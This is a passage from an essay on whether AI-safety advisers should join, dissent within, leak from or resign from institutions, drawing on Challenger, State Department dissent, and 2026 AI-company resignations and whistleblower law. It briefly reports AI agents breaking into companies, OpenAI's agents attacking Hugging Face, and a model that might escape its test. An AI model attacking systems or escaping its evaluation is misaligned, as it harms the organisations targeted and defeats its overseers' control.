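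The person making this estimate usually has a stake in the answer too. An adviser who likes her job and her access will tend to overrate her contribution, and the effectiveness trap gives her a respectable reason to do so. Someone who has already refused a seat may overestimate the strong policy's chance of being adopted. Both would benefit from showing their estimates to a friend who has no stake in the answer.

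The calculation also treats the weak policy as an alternative to the strong one. If the weak policy prepares the way for the strong one, as the European guidelines may have done, taking part could raise the chance above 20 per cent.

Metzinger was one of 52 advisers, and the group would have looked much the same without him. But by his count only four of them were ethicists, and if all four had left together, the Commission would have had to publish ethics guidelines from a group with no ethicists. Advisers who each consider only their own departure may conclude that leaving makes no difference, even when leaving together would.

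### What staying away costs

When an advocate refuses to take part, the harm is easy to overlook because it falls on other people. In the calculation, the weak policy removes 4 fewer units whenever it passes without her, and those units may be real accidents. Her seat may also go to someone less worried about safety. Inside the institution, she might have noticed a danger before any outsider could, and eaten lunch every day with engineers who otherwise never talk to anyone worried about their work.

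An institution in a crisis turns to the people it already has. The World Bank's environmental specialists had long had little effect on its lending, but when the scandal over the Amazon road forced the Bank to write environmental rules, they knew what the rules should say. If they had left in 1980 to avoid lending credibility to bad projects, the Bank would have had to start from nothing.

Critics might have forced the Bank to change sooner if it had had no environmental office to point to, so the example does not settle the matter. But it does show that a role can be close to ceremonial for years and become useful later. An adviser in such a role should ask whether anything is likely to make it useful. In the Bank's case, campaigners and Congress were pressing from outside for the changes its specialists wanted.

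A refusal also works only if people notice it. If a little-known researcher turns down a place on a committee, the committee loses only her help. Her name would have added little credibility if she had joined, so she has less reason to stay away than a famous researcher does.

### Terms to settle before joining

An adviser's bargaining position is usually strongest before she accepts, while the institution still wants her name. Once she has joined, resigning can mean disappointing colleagues and losing months of work. Metzinger had spent many months discussing his red lines with the group before he learned that it would not keep them.

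The most valuable term of participation is probably the right to publish a disagreement. Metzinger was free to write his article as soon as the guidelines came out, which is why people outside the group know what happened to the red lines. METR's staff have a version of this right at Anthropic. Without it, an adviser who loses the argument is still listed as a contributor, and readers will take that as approval.

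She can also ask how the institution will use her name. A report can list her as consulted without suggesting that she endorsed it, and she can insist on approving any sentence that mentions her. She should be wary of explaining the policy to its critics, as Thomson and his colleagues did. If a minister wants her to meet a worried delegation, she can agree on condition that a decision-maker comes too.

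Another useful term of participation is the freedom to keep supporting the stronger policy in public. A company that signed the September accord could have said the same day which law it wanted Congress to pass. That would have made it much harder for the law's opponents to cite the signature. Institutions often resist this because they want a united front, and many governments bar their officials from campaigning at all.

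The effectiveness trap calls for a different precaution, because the adviser has to guard against her own reasoning. Before she starts, she can list the few things the policy must contain, set a date by which she expects them, and give the list to someone outside the institution who will ask her about it. If the policy still lacks them on that date, she takes her name off the document or leaves the post. She may have good reasons to revise the list, since evidence about AI changes quickly, but she will have to explain them to someone who does not share her wish to stay.

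A junior employee can negotiate very little of this, but she can still keep the list and choose not to volunteer when the company looks for a sincere person to reassure the public. An institution that wants an expert's advice loses little by letting her disagree in print, so a flat refusal suggests that it mainly wanted to use her name.

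## Dissenting, leaking and resigning

If an adviser's deadline passes and the policy still lacks what she asked for, she has several choices short of leaving. The table lists them roughly in order of how many people learn of the disagreement and how much she risks.

| Option | Who learns of it | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| Written objection in the file | Her managers, and later any investigators | Some goodwill |
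| Formal dissent channel | Senior leaders | Slower promotion |
| Refusing to sign | Everyone working on the decision | Her place on the project |
| Speaking publicly while employed | Anyone | Her job |
| Leaking | Anyone, though they may not learn her name | Her job, and prison if the material is classified |
| Resigning publicly | Anyone | Her salary, access and unvested shares |

Leaking can harm an employee far more than resigning, especially if she is a researcher whom other companies want to hire. Starting with less risky options, such as written dissent, also makes the later ones more credible, because people will ask someone who resigns over a danger why she never mentioned it in writing.

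### Objections on the record

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned a vice-president in a memo that a failed seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Six months later a seal failed on a cold morning and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The memo did not stop the launch, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident used it to show that the company had known of the danger.

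The US State Department has had a formal route for disagreement, the Dissent Channel, since 1971, when many of its staff opposed the Vietnam War. An employee can use it to send a message to the policy planning staff, who pass it to the department's leaders and must send a substantive reply. The rules forbid managers to punish anyone for using the channel.

Dissenters have seldom changed the policy they objected to. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, sent Washington his staff's protest against the US government's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon went on supporting Pakistan, and the State Department recalled Blood. About 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in January 2017, and his press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

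In July 2021, 23 staff at the Kabul embassy used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. The next day, the White House announced flights for Afghans who had helped the United States, so it must have been planning them already. The historian Hannah Gurman argues in *The Dissent Papers* (2012) that the department's managers wanted the channel partly to keep disagreement out of the newspapers.

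At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power stations, employees who disagree with a draft can refuse to concur and attach their reasons, and a manager has to answer in writing. If the agency has already taken a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel then reviews the technical argument, with someone on it from a list the dissenter proposes, and a senior manager decides. The dissenter can appeal and ask the agency to publish the file.

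Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should close until its owner showed it was safe. The agency rejected his argument and the plant kept running, but the agency had to explain its decision, and outside engineers could read the explanation once the documents became public. A dissenter at the State Department can expect a reply, but not a review by people who had no part in the decision.

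California's SB 53 brings a simple version of such a channel to AI. Large developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on the company's response, and brief directors at least quarterly. This makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know. But the law does not require a company to let someone independent examine the argument, as Peck's agency did.

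### Withholding a signature

Allan McDonald was Morton Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site the night before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch. Worried about the cold, he refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch, so his boss in Utah signed it. McDonald told the commission investigating the disaster what had happened, and the company moved him to a lesser job until Congress objected. He later led the redesign of the faulty booster joint.

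The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, had more success. In *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988) he recalls writing his own account of the shuttle's reliability, which the commission was slow to include. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while some engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Feynman also objected to a late recommendation that amounted to praise for NASA. He told the chairman, William Rogers, to take his name off the report unless the recommendation was dropped and his own text appeared unaltered. The commission printed his text as an appendix and made the praise a closing thought instead of a recommendation.

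Thiokol could get the signature it needed from somebody other than McDonald. The commission needed Feynman's in particular, because he had shown on television that the seal material lost its resilience in iced water, and reporters would have asked why his signature was missing. He also had no career at NASA to protect, and he asked only to publish his own views under his name. An AI safety researcher who refuses to approve a risk report is usually closer to McDonald's position, unless the company's rules require her approval or the public knows her.

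### Speaking out while still employed

In June 2025 staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency published a "declaration of dissent" accusing its leaders of ignoring science to benefit polluters. Within days the agency put about 140 of the signers on leave, and it later fired some of them. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 petition had much less to fear, since it was aimed at the government and some of their chief executives had signed or endorsed it.

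Objecting to one's own employer's product is riskier, even in private. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can be sure who is right, and some of those colleagues may decide not to raise objections themselves.

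### Leaks and quiet resistance

The public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary studied officials who work against their superiors' wishes, often in secret, and called this "guerrilla government". One case in her book *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) is about US Fish and Wildlife Service employees in Nevada. Irrigation was drying out the marshes of a wildlife refuge, but their superiors did not want a fight over water. The employees worked behind the scenes with environmental groups and journalists, and helped win a 1990 law that let the government buy water for the marshes.

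O'Leary does not treat every guerrilla as a hero, since officials who are sure of themselves can be wrong. She thinks managers cannot get rid of such resistance but should reduce the need for it by listening early, offering several ways to object, and making clear when debate has ended.

In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2022), Christian Schuster and colleagues used surveys of Brazilian public servants to study which of them resist leaders who act against the public interest. Those who most wanted to serve the public were more willing to resist, through means including open objection and sabotage. An institution therefore can't assume that its most idealistic staff will be its most obedient. But these are survey answers, and far fewer people may act when their own job is at stake.

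Leaks can change policy when internal advice has failed. Edward Snowden gave journalists classified NSA documents in 2013, and in 2015 Congress ended the agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records. Snowden faces criminal charges in the United States and lives in Russia.

A company decides what it will treat as a leak. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he was really fired for a memo warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Leaking details of how a model works could also help a less careful rival build one. An insider can avoid much of this harm by revealing that a model failed a test but not how engineers trained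 it.

### Whom an official serves

The strongest objection to all this is democratic. Voters choose a government, the government appoints ministers, and officials are supposed to carry out the ministers' lawful decisions. If a minister hears an adviser's warning about AI and still chooses growth, that choice is the minister's to make.

Open dissent leaves the decision with the minister, who can answer the adviser, overrule her or move her to another post. An official who secretly delays the policy takes the decision away from the minister, who cannot answer an argument that nobody has made, and voters cannot remove the official. Any method she allows herself is also available to colleagues who want the opposite, such as an official who thinks safety tests waste money and deliberately loses the paperwork.

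Covert resistance therefore needs its own justification. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that officials who disclose secrets should have clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, reveal no more than necessary, and normally give their names so that the public can judge their motives. It also matters whether they tried open channels first. Leaking a document lets the public and its representatives decide what to do about it. Sabotage is harder to defend because it takes that decision away from them.

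Covert resistance can also harm colleagues who object openly. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order making it easier to dismiss many career officials who work on policy, and cited employees who had resisted their leaders as a reason. Officials who have only objected in signed memos lose the same protection.

Employees owe a company a different kind of loyalty. The public did not elect the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic, and most people who would suffer from an AI accident have no say in how either company is run, which weakens the democratic argument against disclosure. But employees are also unelected, and they have promised to keep confidences and accepted pay on those terms. A researcher who secretly weakens a model because she thinks it is dangerous has made a decision for millions of people without telling them.

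### Fellows paid by foundations

Critics have objected to how some safety advocates get into government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded the institute. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics said a wealthy network was steering lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination, and to favour licensing rules that would suit the leading AI companies.

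Horizon answered that the offices choose their fellows, that the fellows work for those offices, and that Horizon does not tell the fellows what to recommend. The practice is also much older than AI safety, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were funding some of the association's AI fellows.

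The answer responds well to the suspicion that donors give orders, but less well to the problem of selection, because a funder that trains people who already share its worries has no need to instruct them. A senator's office can address this by disclosing who pays the fellow and by hearing from people with other worries. If the fellow writes a signed memo urging the senator to regulate AI, the senator can consider the source of her salary when deciding how much weight to give it. The charge would be much more serious if she hid that source or worked against the senator's decisions.

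### How often officials resign in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined several hundred resignations of senior American officials between 1900 and 1969. Fewer than one in ten officials protested publicly as they left. The others went quietly, and the public often had no way to know of any disagreement.

Officials had good reasons to stay silent, apart from the effectiveness trap that keeps some from leaving at all. Many hoped to return under another president, who would want people known for discretion. Weisband and Franck thought American public life suffered because so few people who knew the facts were willing to describe them.

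Researchers who leave AI companies are in a better position than those officials because they can find other work quickly and reach millions of people through social media. This may explain why public resignations have become common in AI. Because of these advantages, some researchers also give up less by resigning, so the public may infer less from their decision.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

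On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

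The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the first had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. The blogger paddo, who reports these view counts in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), attributes the difference to senior people at the companies who publicly agreed with Coxon.

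Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems. Both were current employees, so their warnings could not be put down to bitterness towards a former employer.

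Their agreement probably explains part of the reach, but other things had changed since Leike left. AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, and more than 1,300 employees had signed the petition. Coxon had also given an interview to *The Wall Street Journal*, which published it 18 minutes before his first post. Some critics took that as a sign of a campaign, but it is sensible for someone who resigns in order to be heard to call a newspaper first, and the arrangement has no bearing on what Hubinger and Marks said.

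Coxon knew less about Anthropic than some of the coverage implied. He had been there for four months, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and left two months before any of his shares vested, which counts in favour of his sincerity. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation revealed no misconduct. It was valuable because it told the public what people inside the company believed, which Hubinger and Marks could confirm with more authority than he had.

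### What the resignation changed

Two days after the posts, sources told Semafor that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The senators hoped to introduce it within a week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by 29 September the talks had stalled, and that Cruz and Klobuchar said no committee would act before the November election. In November members of Congress formed a bipartisan caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*), but by then lawmakers had many reasons to do so besides Coxon's resignation.

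Anthropic's chief executive responded faster. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The resignation may not have prompted the commitment. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Three rival chief executives backed the essay within hours, so it probably took longer than four days to arrange, though Coxon may have affected its timing.

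Amodei also rejected Coxon's suggestion that the companies might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He wanted a slower pace without a halt to training, and he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. But he proposed laws that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Coxon influenced the public debate more than he influenced the company.

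A departure can still help the people who stay. After 169 million people have read a resignation, managers have a reason to respond more carefully to the next memo that raises concerns. Hirschman had this kind of leverage in mind when he wrote that the threat of exit strengthens voice, but it works only while managers believe that others might resign too.

### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, about ten days before Coxon, to join the evaluator METR. He had meant to explain his departure later, but Coxon's posts persuaded him to write at once. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an accident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

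He went to METR because he thought politicians would not act to hold AI progress at its current pace while the public could not see what the companies were doing. He believed that holding that pace would be a gain and that engineers could build the tools for it. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders check that they followed their own safety rules. As an adviser he had seen evidence he could not publish, and METR publishes its work.

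METR's work that autumn suggests what such a move can achieve. In November its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used close access to Anthropic's staff and records to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment made public a finding that a safety researcher employed by Anthropic could hardly have announced. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

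The assessment also shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions and say how much it had left out, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that they were taking a good deal on trust. Benton's ability to speak about Anthropic will depend on similar terms, since he is constrained by what he learned there as well as by METR's agreement.

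Neither departure shows that leaving is generally better than staying. Coxon built models and did not work on safety, so Anthropic lost no safety staff when he left. Benton's old team did lose a researcher, and METR gained someone who knew where to look. Hubinger and Marks had told the public much the same thing as Coxon, and they kept their access to unreleased models and their say in how the company trains them. They could speak publicly and stay because Anthropic tolerated it. At a company that would have fired them, they would have had to choose. Zarkesh's letter also suggests that some insiders see their employer's strategy clearly only after they leave.

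### OpenAI's exit agreements

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI when he accused it of acting irresponsibly. Two years earlier, the accusation might have put those shares at risk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

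Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign its exit agreement, with nearly $2 million at stake. After Vox's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to do so and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

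In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to set up a way for staff to reach the board and regulators anonymously, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Kokotajlo got his result through publicity, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law would have given him little help.

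### What the law protected in 2026

American law mostly protects employees who report that somebody has broken a law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking one. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Staff at the US testing centre may therefore have better protection, at least on paper, than staff at the companies whose models they test.

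California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by forbidding AI developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high threshold for such a risk and protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Coxon, who trained models, might not have qualified, and the law does not protect anyone for posting on X.

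Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger, whether or not it breaks a law. Employees would need only to reasonably believe the danger existed, and could report it inside or outside the company. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes over these reports into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same terms to the annual defence bill, with protection for contractors.

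Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to explain why the difference matters. If an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that the model might escape its test and had warned a government agency, she could not easily have named a law that the company was breaking, and it is unclear whether any existing protection would have applied. Koch works to support AI whistleblowers, so the group has an interest in stronger laws, but the statutes do contain the gap they describe.

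Courts have applied the same danger-based standard to federal employees for decades, and have required more than a general disagreement over policy. That weakens the case a company could make that the standard invites staff to take every lost argument to the government. A researcher would do better with a test result and a dated memo than with a prediction about superintelligence, which is another reason to put an objection in writing first.
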